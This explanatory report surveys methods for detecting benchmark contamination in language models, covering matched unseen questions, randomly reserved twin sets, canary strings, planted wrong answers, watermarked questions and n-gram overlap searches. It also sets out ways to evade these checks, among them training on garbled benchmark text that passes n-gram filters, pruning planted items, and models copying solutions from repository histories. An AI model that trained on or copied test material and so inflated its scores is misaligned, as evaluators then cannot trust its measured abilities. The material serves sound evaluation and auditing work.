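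The researchers repeated the experiment on 400 LiveCodeBench problems. After a model reworded the problems so that the same solutions still worked, the earlier drops for GPT-4 and GPT-4o were no longer clear. The models may have remembered the original wording and lost that advantage when it changed. To find out why, the researchers took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an open model, and estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% of the model-written ones.

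A lower score on unseen questions is evidence of contamination, but the absence of a drop doesn't rule contamination out, and Zhang, Dev and colleagues explicitly decline to infer that it does. They suggest that their 2.2-point rise may have occurred because recent papers produced easier questions. A difference in difficulty of that size could hide 2 points of inflation.

### Altering the old questions

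An auditor can also create unseen questions by altering public ones. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and used them to generate 50 altered copies of the 100-question test, each with new names and numbers. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the center of the distribution of scores on the altered copies, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

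Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. But all 25 models took the same 100 originals, so the 21 results aren't independent. If those originals happened to have numbers that were easy to work with, nearly every model would do better on them. The team kept the new numbers in similar ranges to limit this. They also treated the spread in scores between altered copies as a sign of fragile reasoning. Gemma2-9B's scores on its best and worst copies were more than 12 points apart, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically span about 18 points.

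Some alterations test something other than contamination. When the team added a clause that looked relevant but wasn't, scores fell by up to 65%. The same clause could also mislead a model that had never seen GSM8K, so the drop isn't an estimate of how much contamination inflated the scores.

Altered items have a statistical advantage because each is paired with an original. Suppose that in 500 pairs, a model gets only the original right in 8% and only the altered version right in 4%. The gap is again 4 points, but the margin of error is now 3 points rather than 5, because pairs in which the model gets both versions right or both wrong cancel out. The auditor can now rule out luck as the cause of the gap, but not a difference in difficulty.

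### When the unseen test is harder

Comparing scores on two benchmarks can be badly misleading when they differ in difficulty, as the recent coding benchmarks SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro do. Verified has 500 bug-fixing tasks from public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a top score of 80.9%, found that the leading models it tested had seen some of the tasks or solutions, and recommended the newer Pro instead. Clauday's blog post *OpenAI Just Killed SWE-bench Verified* gives Claude Opus 4.5's scores as 80.9% on Verified and 45.9% on Pro, and concludes that half of the model's apparent skill came from leakage.

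A model's lower score on SWE-Bench Pro than on another public benchmark doesn't show that it had seen the other benchmark's questions. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes a test that is harder by design, with 1,865 tasks that may take a professional hours or days and often require changes to several files. A model that had seen neither benchmark would also score lower on Pro.

The two tests also have different faults. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken, and a separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15 to 24% unsolvable. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro on 8 July 2026. In Verified, which has 500 tasks, OpenAI reviewed 138 hard ones and found material problems in 59.4% of them, or about 82. Pro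 has also had leaks. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories. Copying would raise scores on Pro and make the gap smaller. The 35-point gap combines all of these effects, which can't be separated using the two scores alone.

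One remedy is to see how far other models fall. *ConStat*, from May 2024, does this in four steps:

1. Run a set of reference models on the public benchmark and on the unseen one. The original study used 20.
2. Fit a curve, *H*, that converts a score on the unseen benchmark into the score to expect on the public one.
3. Put the suspect model's unseen score into the curve.
4. Subtract the expected public score from the actual one.

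$$\hat{\delta} = S_{\text{public}} - H(S_{\text{unseen}})$$

In the paper's illustration, the suspect model scores 60% on the unseen benchmark and 72% on the public one. Reference models at that level on the unseen benchmark usually score 37% on the public one, so the estimated inflation is 35 points. Subtracting the suspect model's unseen score from its public score would have given 12. The method repeats the calculation on random resamples of both the questions and the reference models to get an interval for the estimate.

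To test the method, the team fine-tuned 61 usable models on benchmark items or rewordings of them. When the unseen set consisted of newly generated items, the method detected 98% of these models, and its estimates closely followed the true effects. When the unseen set consisted of reworded items, it detected 89% of the models trained on the original wording. For Mistral-7B, a real model, it estimated 8 points of inflation on GSM8K, with a lower bound of 4.5 points.

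The correction assumes that the suspect model differs from the reference models only in general ability and contamination. When the team compared GSM8K with MathQA, a multiple-choice test, Phi-2 appeared to be inflated by 36 points. They suspect the format was the cause, since MathQA required an immediate answer and Phi-2's strength was working through a problem in steps. The correction also measures inflation only relative to the reference models. If those models have all been exposed to the public items too, the curve treats their shared advantage as a difference in difficulty. This is a serious problem for SWE-bench Verified, because the frontier models that would make the closest references have also been exposed to it.

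Yang and colleagues tried to equalise difficulty by pairing each SWE-bench Verified task they used with another bug fix from the same project, matched on date, length of the bug report and size of the change. The models saw only the project's name and the bug report, and guessed which files the fix had changed. The team removed pairs in which a report gave away the answer, leaving 100 pairs. GPT-4.1 named a correct file within three guesses for 71% of the benchmark tasks and 61% of the matched fixes, a gap of 10 points with an interval from −3 to +23. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the gap was 7 points, with an interval from −7 to +21.

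Both results are inconclusive, and more pairs wouldn't remove every doubt. Human reviewers had chosen the Verified tasks for their clear descriptions, which could make the files easier to guess. The comparison tasks were also public, so the models may have seen them. Finding the right file is only part of fixing a bug, so even a clear gap wouldn't measure how much the benchmark score is inflated.

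### A twin reserved at random

All of these methods try to recreate a fair comparison after the benchmark is public. In August 2026 *Excess Separability* proposed setting one up in advance. The builders of a benchmark would choose some of the finished items at random and hold them back as an unpublished twin, which auditors could later obtain under an agreement not to pass it on.

Random choice matters because every item has the same chance of landing in the twin. Let *c*ᵢ be the probability that some model would get item *i* right without exposure, and let the full pool have *N* items. Averaged over all the ways the draw could have gone,

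$$\mathbb{E}[\text{clean public score}] = \mathbb{E}[\text{twin score}] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

If only public items leak, and seeing them doesn't help with the twin, the expected gap equals the inflation. Nobody has to measure difficulty or know what makes an item hard. The interval already allows for chance differences between the two sets. An auditor can also test the gap without a formula by reshuffling the public and twin labels thousands of times and counting how often a gap at least as large appears.

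Splitting by date gives no such guarantee. *Excess Separability* describes a classifier used to tell two sets of text apart without consulting the model under test. Its accuracy was about 86% on WikiMIA, which separates Wikipedia passages by date, and about 51%, close to guessing, on a test file that other researchers had split at random. Texts that differ in topic or style may still be equally difficult, but an auditor who uses a date split has to show that they are.

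Having a private set of questions isn't enough to make the comparison reliable. SWE-bench Pro's public, held-out and commercial sets come from separate groups of 11, 12 and 18 code repositories, so a gap in scores between them could reflect differences between the repositories. To make a private set that matches the public one, the benchmark's owner would have to draw tasks for both at random from the same pool, keeping near-duplicates in the same set so that a public task doesn't give away a private one.

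Comparing the public benchmark with its reserved twin measures only how much higher a model scores on the public items. Derivative and distributional contamination can raise both scores and leave the gap near zero. Reserving items also makes the public benchmark smaller. With a pool of 1,000 items and accuracy near 80%, the margin of error on the gap is about 5 points if half the items are reserved and about 6 if a fifth are.

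A random twin can't be made for a benchmark whose items are all public. Once a twin is published, it can't be used to test later models. Testing a closed model on its developer's servers gives a valid result, but the developer's next model may have been trained on the questions. Without an enclave or other protection, a twin therefore allows roughly one clean test per developer. Auditors can test open models privately as often as they like. Even a secret twin stops being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly on both sets. Zhang and colleagues planned for this by promising to release GSM1k when three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 if that came first.

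Benchmark owners can use a twin for longer if they divide it at random into batches. Zhang and colleagues kept back a few finished GSM1k problems in case the rest leaked through the developers' servers. With larger batches, an auditor could check whether a used batch had leaked by comparing a model's scores on it and on a fresh one. If each batch had 500 questions, the comparison would again have a margin of error of about 5 points, and the fresh batch would no longer be fresh for that developer.

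## Canary strings and other planted markers

A benchmark's owner can publish every question and plant a marker in the files. Some markers help developers find the questions and remove them from training data. Others change how a model behaves if it trains on them. The owner has to add the marker before release, or unmarked copies of the questions will circulate.

### The BIG-bench canary

The best-known marker comes from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), a large collection of language-model tasks from 2022. Every file contains a notice that benchmark data should never appear in training data, followed by the canary string, an identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, discussions of the benchmark were supposed to include the string too.

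A developer searches its training data for the canary string and drops every document that contains it. The search takes little compute and doesn't require a copy of the benchmark questions. Many later benchmarks built their own canaries around the BIG-bench string, so filtering on that string also removes documents containing those canaries, even if the developer doesn't know about the benchmarks.

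The BIG-bench team could only ask developers to filter out files containing the string. The filter also misses any copy without the string, such as twenty questions that someone pastes into a forum without the file header. If a developer cuts long files into pieces before filtering, the filter removes only the piece that contains the string.

Many older benchmarks have no canary. *Excess Separability* lists ARC (school science questions), HellaSwag (a test of common sense), MATH and MMLU among them. All four are used in combined leaderboards.

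### What a reproduced string shows

There are 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible strings of 32 hexadecimal digits, so a model that produces the right one hasn't guessed it. If it wasn't in the prompt and the model couldn't search the web, the string must have been in the training data.

A model that reproduces the BIG-bench canary string may not have trained on the test questions, because people also quote the string in blog posts and in discussions of whether models know it. Suppose an auditor starts with a 50% probability that the BIG-bench files were in the training data, and that a model would reproduce the string 80% of the time if they were and 40% of the time if they weren't. Reproducing the string then raises the probability to 67%, and failing to reproduce it lowers the probability to 25%. These numbers are invented, but any realistic ones would also leave a lot of doubt.

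Reproduction of the canary is much stronger evidence about the filter, because a model can't learn a string from data that never contains it. If a developer says it dropped every document with the canary and the model still outputs the string, the filter missed at least one copy.

A model that fails to produce the string may still have trained on the questions. The copies it saw may have lost the string, or the developer may have deleted it with a single find-and-replace and kept the rest of the file. The string may also have appeared too rarely for the model to memorise it. A developer can also block the string in the model's output. The wording of the prompt matters too. In one informal test, GPT-4o-mini usually gave the right string when the user wrote "BIG-bench", but never did in about six attempts with "BIG-BENCH".

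An auditor who can read log-probabilities has a better test, which doesn't depend on the model reciting the canary string. They generate 999 random strings in the same format and check whether the model gives the real string a higher probability than all of them. If the benchmark's owner drew the real string at random, a model that had never seen it would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking it first. The test still can't show whether the training data included the benchmark questions along with the string.

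### Models that know the string

The evidence is strongest for GPT-4. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024), a short blog entry, reports that the base model (the version before fine-tuning) reproduced the canary string and large parts of the code for four of the 19 BIG-bench tasks tested. OpenAI had already acknowledged that parts of BIG-bench got into GPT-4's training data by accident. Reproducing the code shows that GPT-4 was exposed to those four tasks, but not how much that raised its scores, so it doesn't support the blog entry's conclusion that language models do so well on benchmarks because they were trained on the tests.

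For Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, the only reported evidence is that they reproduce the canary string. Dave Orr, a Google AI product manager at DeepMind, confirmed that Google doesn't filter on canaries. It searches for the benchmark questions themselves and drops text that includes them, whether or not a canary is present. It is therefore unsurprising that a Gemini model knows the string, and this is weak evidence that any questions got through the filter.

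Orr considers Google's method stronger than filtering on canaries, though he accepts that it isn't perfect and would do both if it were up to him. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* considers it weaker, because it could miss three kinds of text:

- benchmarks that Google didn't think to exclude
- published transcripts of models working through test problems
- discussions of an answer, such as ornithologists debating a benchmark question about hummingbirds

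Orr replied that the filter should catch the transcripts and the discussions, because they include the question. It presumably wouldn't catch a discussion that settles the answer without quoting the question, but the ornithologists are unlikely to have added a canary to their posts, so filtering on canaries wouldn't catch it either. The first objection is harder to answer, because a shared canary can catch benchmarks that aren't on the developer's list, which a search for known questions would miss. *gemini 3 pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, a review of Gemini 3 Pro, also favours using both filters.

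Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces the BIG-bench canary string, even though Anthropic says it filtered for it. In the model's system card, the document that accompanies its release, Anthropic says it filtered on canaries from BIG-bench and the Alignment Research Center, and dropped whole collections of associated documents as well as single files. The string may have appeared with unusual formatting, one of the datasets may have bypassed the filter, or the model may have trained on text from an earlier model that had memorized the string. Anthropic's public statements don't establish the cause, and an auditor would need its filtering records to find out.

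Anthropic also found that its filters had missed reworded questions from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, along with official solutions and answers written by models. It suggested attaching canaries to new evaluations and to any published model responses. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic refers back to the same filtering procedure and warns that contamination may have inflated the model's score of 99.79% on the 2025 AIME.

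### A canary only on private items

A canary is more useful to an auditor if it appears only on items that outsiders should not have. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents treat job applicants, borrowers and patients differently when only the name changes. It has a 28-character token on every private item and on none of the public ones. A model that produced the token would seem to have seen the private file.

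But they also published the token in the benchmark's repository. They acknowledge that reproducing the token therefore points to a leak only if the developer never had access to the repository, and a developer that trains on crawled web pages could hardly show that. The owner could avoid this problem by publishing one token and attaching a second only to private items, revealing only the second token's hash.

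The owner also has to decide whether to include the private token in the prompt with each question. If the token is included, it will mark any prompts the developer keeps and trains on, but the developer can see and delete it. If the owner leaves the token out, it can reveal only a leak of the file.

The AgentFairBench detector looks for the exact token and for near matches with up to four changed characters. Morla and colleagues ran it on 528 pieces of model-written text and got no false alarms, which suggests a false-positive rate below about 0.6% on such text. They also calculate that the token has about a 2 × 10⁻³⁴ chance of appearing at a given position in random text.

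That figure treats all 28 characters as random, but the first 22 spell out the benchmark's name and the word "canary". If a model knew the naming pattern and invented the last six characters, it would match the token exactly about once in 17 million attempts. The near-match rule requires only two of those six characters to be right, which would happen about 5% of the time. The trial couldn't have revealed this weakness, because none of the prompts behind the 528 texts contained the token. A long random ending would fix this problem.

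Morla and colleagues call their canary a tripwire rather than a contamination test, which is fair because a hit could also mean that someone pasted the repository into the prompt.

### Planted answers

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *DyePack*, plant wrong answers in the public benchmark, which lets them calculate the false-positive rate exactly. Their method works like this for a multiple-choice test:

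1. The owner writes several trigger phrases, such as "Trust your intuition", and adds each one to its own group of questions.
2. For each phrase, the owner draws one answer option at random and marks it as correct for every question in that group, whether it is or not.
3. The owner mixes these questions with the genuine ones and publishes the whole set.
4. To check a model, the owner asks it the marked questions and notes its most common answer for each phrase. If that is the planted option, the phrase counts as a match.

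Suppose the questions have four options and the owner uses three phrases. For each phrase, a clean model has a most common answer, perhaps because it tends to pick C when unsure. The owner drew the planted option at random, so it matches that answer with probability 1/4. The three draws are independent, so all three match with probability (1/4)³ = 1/64, or 1.6%. Exactly two can match in three ways, each with probability (1/4)² × 3/4 = 3/64, so at least two match with probability 9/64 + 1/64 = 10/64, or 15.6%. An owner who wanted a false-positive rate below 5% would have to require all three matches.

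In general, with *B* phrases and *K* options, the probability that a clean model matches on at least *t* phrases is

$$P(\text{at least } t \text{ matches}) = \sum_{i=t}^{B} \binom{B}{i} \left(\frac{1}{K}\right)^i \left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)^{B-i}$$

With eight phrases and ten options, the probability of getting at least four matches by chance is 0.5%. If there are only four options, it takes at least six matches to bring that probability down to 0.4%.

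To test the method, Cheng, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on marked test sets, going through each set once. A tenth of the items in each set were planted. In a demonstration with a single phrase, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave the planted answer on 9.2% of the marked questions before this training and on 97.5% afterwards. The main results with eight phrases were:

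| Test set | Options | Matches, trained models | Matches, clean models | False-positive rate at the lowest trained count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (part) | 10 | 8 for four models, 7 for one | 0 or 1 | 0.000073% |
| Big-Bench-Hard (part) | 7 | 8 for all five | 0 or 1 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca (open-ended) | 10 | 8 for four models, 4 for one | 0 | 0.5% |

Alpaca has no answer options, so the researchers planted opening phrases for the replies instead. They report a false-positive rate of 5.02% for the model with four matches, but their formula gives 0.502%. A single phrase would not be enough, because with one phrase on MMLU-Pro, two of the five clean models matched it by chance.

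The false-positive rate comes from the owner's random draw, which happens only once. If many clean models tend to answer C and the owner happens to draw C, those models will all match. Tests of 100 related models are therefore not 100 independent trials.

The rate also doesn't measure how many contaminated models the method misses. The main experiments made detection fairly easy, because each model trained on the whole test set shortly before the check. A small leak early in pretraining would probably leave a weaker trace. Smaller benchmarks also gave weaker results, especially with many phrases. A developer who wanted to cheat could have a strong model solve the public questions and then delete those whose marked answers looked wrong. Cheng, Wang and colleagues don't claim that the method catches every contaminated model, but they argue that having to remove the planted items would at least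 make cheating take more effort.

### Watermarked questions

Planted answers are deliberate errors in the public file. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) instead mark the wording of the questions and leave the answers unchanged.

A language model rephrases each question. Before the model chooses a token, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random split of the vocabulary into two halves. The procedure then makes the tokens in one half, called "green", more likely. In one example, 73% of the tokens in the rephrased question were green.

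To test a suspect model, the owner feeds it the published questions and records which token it considers most likely at each position. A clean model's prediction is green half the time, because the split is random and the model doesn't know the key. A model that has memorised the questions tends to predict the tokens that actually come next, and most of those are green. If *s* of *N* predictions are green, the probability that a clean model would do at least as well is

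$$p = \sum_{i=s}^{N} \binom{N}{i} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^N$$

With 10,000 predictions, an uncontaminated model should get about 5,000 green ones, with a standard deviation of 50. A count of 5,155 has a *p*-value of about 0.001, so an excess of about 1.5 percentage points is enough to raise suspicion. Each combination of a prediction and its preceding tokens counts only once, because repeats wouldn't be independent.

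The *p*-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the model didn't train on the benchmark. Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe it as an upper bound on the probability that the model didn't train on the benchmark. Suppose an auditor tests 1,000 models, five of them contaminated, and flags any with a *p* below 0.001. The test should flag about one clean model, so even if it flags all five contaminated ones, about one in six flagged models is clean.

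They tested the method by training 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens, with different amounts of leaked test material. When the leak raised the ARC-Easy score by 5 points, *p* was 0.001. For clean models it was close to 0.5, as it should be. Rewording had a modest effect on difficulty. Models ranked the same on the original and reworded ARC-Easy, but a small Llama model went from 38% to 42% on a reworded part of MMLU. The same thing happened when they reworded the questions without a watermark.

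*STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports less success with this test. With a moderate watermark and four copies of the benchmark items in the training data, the test missed the contamination on both ARC-Challenge (*p* = 0.61) and MMLU (*p* = 0.13). The paper proposes a competing method, which detected the contamination easily, so an independent comparison would be useful. It also points out that Sander and colleagues' test works only if the rephrasing model and the suspect model divide text into the same tokens.

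The test needs the model's prediction at every position in the question, which an auditor who sees only the model's answers can't get. Anyone can run it on an open model. For a closed model, Sander and colleagues suggest that the developer run it, but then the auditor has to trust the developer's result.

### Which markers survive rewording

Rewording is a serious problem for planted markers, because training on reworded questions can still raise a score.

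| Marker | Access needed to check it | Likely effect of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Canary string | Answers | Lost unless someone copies it across |
| DyePack | Answers, plus the owner's list of phrases | Trigger phrases probably lost; wrong answers may remain |
| Watermark | Predictions at every position | Mostly lost, because it depends on the exact tokens |

The wrong answers are the most promising part, since paraphrasing barely weakened the effect of the arbitrary facts in Singh's LeakScale experiments. A benchmark's owner could plant a few questions about invented facts, such as the birthplace of a fictional chemist, and draw each answer at random from ten options. A clean model would match each answer one time in ten, and the DyePack formula would apply. A paraphrase would have to keep the invented fact for the question to make sense. This extension of both results is untested, and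 a careful developer could still notice that the chemist doesn't exist.

### What an auditor could require

An auditor who relies on planted answers needs proof that the benchmark's owner chose them before seeing any model's results. Otherwise a dishonest owner could frame a competitor. With ten answer options, the owner could search 200 phrases in the published file, find about 20 where the competitor's most common answer happened to match, and present eight of them as the planted ones. The formula would then give a false-positive rate of one in 100 million, even though the competitor's model had done nothing wrong. To prevent this, the owner can publish a hash of the phrases and planted answers when it releases the benchmark, and show them to the auditor later. The same applies to a watermark's secret key.

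If a developer says it filters on canaries, an auditor could ask for a log for each dataset, including data for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The log should list the strings searched for, the date and the number of documents removed. If the developer reports removing nothing from a large web crawl, the filter probably didn't work, because many web pages quote the BIG-bench string.

The auditor can also test the filter without reading the training data. They could give the developer's staff 100 harmless documents containing the canary string, some with odd line breaks or changed capitals and some cut into pieces, to run through the same software as the real data, then count how many the filter fails to remove. This shows what the filter catches on the day of the test. Only the log, which the developer writes, can connect that result to the model whose score is in question.

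## Searching training data for test questions

Searching for a canary string finds only the files that still contain it. Developers can also search their training data for the test questions, as Google does. Most developers that describe their decontamination look for copied text, usually by comparing n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens).

### How an overlap search works

1. Normalise the test items and the training data, for instance by removing capitals and punctuation, so that trivial differences don't hide a copy.
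2. Cut each item into n-grams. An item of *k* tokens has *k* − *n* + 1 of them.
3. Put the items' n-grams in a lookup table, then read through the training data and check each of its n-grams against the table. A developer that expects to check many benchmarks can index the training data instead, which avoids reading all of it again each time.
4. Score each item by how much of it turned up.
5. Compare the score with a threshold. Before training, the developer can remove the matching documents. After training, it can only drop the flagged items from the benchmark and recalculate the model's score.

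Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, describe three ways to do step 4. Binary overlap flags an item as soon as one n-gram matches. The other two measure how much of the item matches:

$$\text{Jaccard overlap} = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the item}} \qquad \text{token overlap} = \frac{\text{tokens covered by a match}}{\text{all tokens in the item}}$$

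### One question through the search

Take an invented test item:

> A ferry leaves the pier with 48 passengers. At the first island a quarter of them get off and seven people board. How many passengers are now on the ferry? Show your working and give your final answer as a whole number with no units.

The test question has 45 words. If each word is one token, it contains 33 13-grams. Three of these lie entirely within the last 15 words, which are a stock instruction.

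Suppose someone has posted a paraphrase: "Forty-eight people set out on a boat. At the first stop one in four leaves and seven others join. How many are aboard now?" Someone else has copied the question but written "forty-eight" for 48 and "7" for seven. The table shows the results of applying three rules to these two texts and three others. The last rule requires both a shared 13-gram and a similarity of at least 60%. Similarity is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the shorter text.

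| Text in the training data | 13-grams found | Any match | Over 40% of 13-grams | Match plus 60% similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 33 of 33 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Copy with the two numbers rewritten | 13 of 33 | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Paraphrase | 0 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Spanish translation | 0 | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Unrelated question with the same instruction | 3 of 33 | Flagged wrongly | Cleared | Cleared |

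Changing two words destroys 20 of the 33 n-grams, because each word belongs to as many as 13 of them. Shorter n-grams survive editing better but match more stock phrases. With 8-grams, the edited copy scores 61% and the unrelated question 21%. With 20-grams, they score 23% and zero. The longest run of words the paraphrase shares with the original is "at the first", so the developer would have to search for three-word runs to catch it, which would also flag a huge number of unrelated pages.

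Searches turn up many stock phrases. In The Pile, a public training corpus, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues found 13-grams from test sets that were only the alphabet, the name of a camera lens or the usual opening of a programming problem. One remedy is to ignore common n-grams. When OpenAI filtered GPT-3's training data in 2020, it looked for any shared 13-gram but ignored those that occurred more than ten times in the data.

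In 2023, OpenAI checked GPT-4's training data by removing spaces and symbols, picking three random 50-character stretches of each test item, and flagging the item if any of them appeared in the data. The ferry question has 185 letters and digits, so there are 136 stretches to pick from. The edited copy contains 57 of them, so the chance that at least one of the three picks matches it is 1 − (79/136)³, or 80%. The unrelated question contains 13, so the chance that it causes a false alarm is 26%. Because the picks are random, two runs of this search can give different results for the same item even if both are done honestly.

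### What developers have disclosed

Most of the rules below come from Zhang, Klyman and colleagues or from *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). The last comes from *L20-Edu-135M* (Li, 2026), which describes a very small model trained on a single GPU.

| Model | Year | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Any shared 13-gram |
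| GPT-4 | 2023 | Any of three random 50-character stretches |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | Enough tokens in shared 8-grams, with a separate threshold for each benchmark |
| Qwen2 | 2024 | At least 13 tokens in the same order, making up 60% of the shorter text |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | Shared 10-grams |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Shared n-grams, plus a "semantic" check without details |
| Olmo 3 | 2025 | Shared 13-grams, followed by further checks |
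| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | Exact question-answer pairs, or over 40% overlap in 20-grams |
| L20-Edu-135M | 2026 | A shared 13-gram and a similarity of at least 0.60 |

Spiesberger and colleagues note that newer releases either don't mention decontamination or refer back to older documents. However, a third-party summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview mentions one addition, a filter that recognises copied images by their perceptual hashes (short codes that similar images share).

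Even a fairly detailed disclosure can leave out what an auditor needs. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that contained five or more exact question-answer pairs, so a page with four would pass that step. For longer items, it removed documents with more than a 40% overlap in 20-grams "with any evaluation", but didn't explain what the 40% is a share of. If a 1,000-token web page contains a whole 200-token test item, all of the item's 20-grams match, but they make up only 18% of the page's. This step would therefore remove the page only if the 40% is a share of the item's 20-grams.

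The first sign that reworded AIME questions had got past these filters was in the model's answers. On one problem, its working ended in 27,903 + 32,768, which is 60,671, but it gave the correct answer, 237.

Before the second phase of training, which used 3 billion tokens, Li built an index from six benchmarks and rejected any training example that shared a 13-gram with a benchmark item and had a similarity ratio of at least 0.60. This removed 23 examples and left nearly 3 million. Eleven of the 23 matched ARC-Challenge, six HellaSwag and six PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Li describes the search as "not a proof of zero contamination".

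Li also gives enough detail for a reader to see what the search didn't cover. The first phase of training used 10 billion tokens, and Li lists only quality and length filters for it. Li also tested the model on GSM8K, which is not among the six benchmarks in the index. The model got only 24 of 1,319 GSM8K problems right, so inflation is hardly a concern there, but the same omission would matter for a large model.

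### Copies in other words

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues report that Shuo Yang's team, which ran the 2023 experiment with reworded test items, also showed that much overlap can remain in training data after filtering with OpenAI's method.

Missed copies also make the recalculated score misleading. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leaked, 50 as exact copies and 150 reworded, and the model correctly answers 95% of the leaked items and 60% of the rest. It scores 67%. A developer that finds and drops only the 50 exact copies gets 65.5% and reports that contamination added 1.5 points, when it actually added 7. This assumes that reworded copies help the model as much as exact ones, and the evidence on that is mixed.

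Spiesberger and colleagues measured how many such copies appear in the training data of Olmo 3. They could do this because the model's developer, the research institute AI2, publishes the data. They converted a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later training data into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar content. They then took the training texts closest to each test item and had a language model judge whether learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. If so, they counted the example as a duplicate. All the problems they checked in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

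They then ran several developers' filters on the duplicates they had found. GPT-4's rule did best, catching 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Anthropic's pipeline caught 0.8% and 0.04%. All the methods combined caught 10.9% and 0.6%. The test was hard because AI2 had already filtered this data and presumably removed many of the copies that such rules can find.

The definition of a duplicate is also very broad. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of MBPP pairs, the two problems are different but the same algorithm solves both. The task in one MBPP item is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The task in its "duplicate" is to find the largest sum of any stretch of a list of integers. A student who solved the first problem after practising on the second would get credit for knowing the method.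 MBPP consists of beginners' exercises, so a large corpus would probably contain their equivalents. A filter that removed all of them would also remove a lot of ordinary teaching material.

An auditor also needs to know how much such duplicates raise scores. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, with and without duplicates of half the murder mysteries in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They used four duplicates per mystery, a rate based on their findings for MBPP. After ten passes through the data, the models trained on the duplicates scored 13 to 17 points higher on those mysteries and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half. Comparing public items with a randomly reserved twin would miss most of this effect, because both scores rise.

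These gains probably overstate what happens in ordinary training. The duplicates made up 5% of the training examples, all in the benchmark's format, so the models may largely have learned how this kind of puzzle works. For Olmo, part of the gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. In a separate experiment with ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, reworded and rearranged duplicates either barely raised scores or lowered them.

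*What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?* (Liu, 2025) shows that models can reproduce text that an overlap search wouldn't find in their training data. In the first of two experiments, Liu's team trained a model, collected passages that it could complete word for word, deleted those exact passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40% of them. When the team deleted everything that shared a 5-gram with the passages, the figure fell to about 1%. Some of the completions that survived the exact deletion are explained by near-copies still in the data, and others need no copy because any competent model will continue a sequence such as "Part I, Part II, Part III" correctly.

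In the second experiment, the team deliberately evaded the search. They fine-tuned the model on garbled versions of a sentence it had never seen, about a sprinter's Olympic debut, with random capitals and replaced tokens. None of these versions shared an n-gram with the original, yet after a few training steps the model could complete the sentence exactly. Normalising the text would undo the capitals but not the replaced tokens. A developer could therefore deliberately train on a benchmark and still pass an n-gram search.

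### Searching data that the auditor can't see

Few developers publish the results of these searches. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues checked the main models of 30 developers in 2024 and found that nine had published enough information to judge overlap. Four had released their training data, and five had published a method with results, three of them only after the researchers contacted them. The researchers didn't judge the quality of the methods, so the nine include GPT-4, for which OpenAI searched only for random stretches of each question. OpenAI had reported results on eight public test sets and overlap for six. It had also claimed that GPT-4's CodeForces result was free of contamination, until a user showed that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

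*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) still lists overlap reporting as a weak point for developers. The index covers 13 companies, named in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). It sets a higher standard than the one behind the count of nine, requiring developers to report the overlap for every capability benchmark on which they publish a score, along with their general method. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Claude 4 a zero on this point because Anthropic had disclosed nothing about overlap. The later system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes Anthropic's method but gives no figures, only "low levels of contamination for many evaluations".

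When a developer does publish a figure, an auditor who can't see the training data has little to check it against. "No overlap found" could come from a thorough search, a partial one or no search at all. There are four ways to give the auditor more than this without handing over the data:

| Method | What the auditor learns | What the auditor still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's code on the developer's machines | Overlap by a known method | That the developer ran the code unchanged on all the data |
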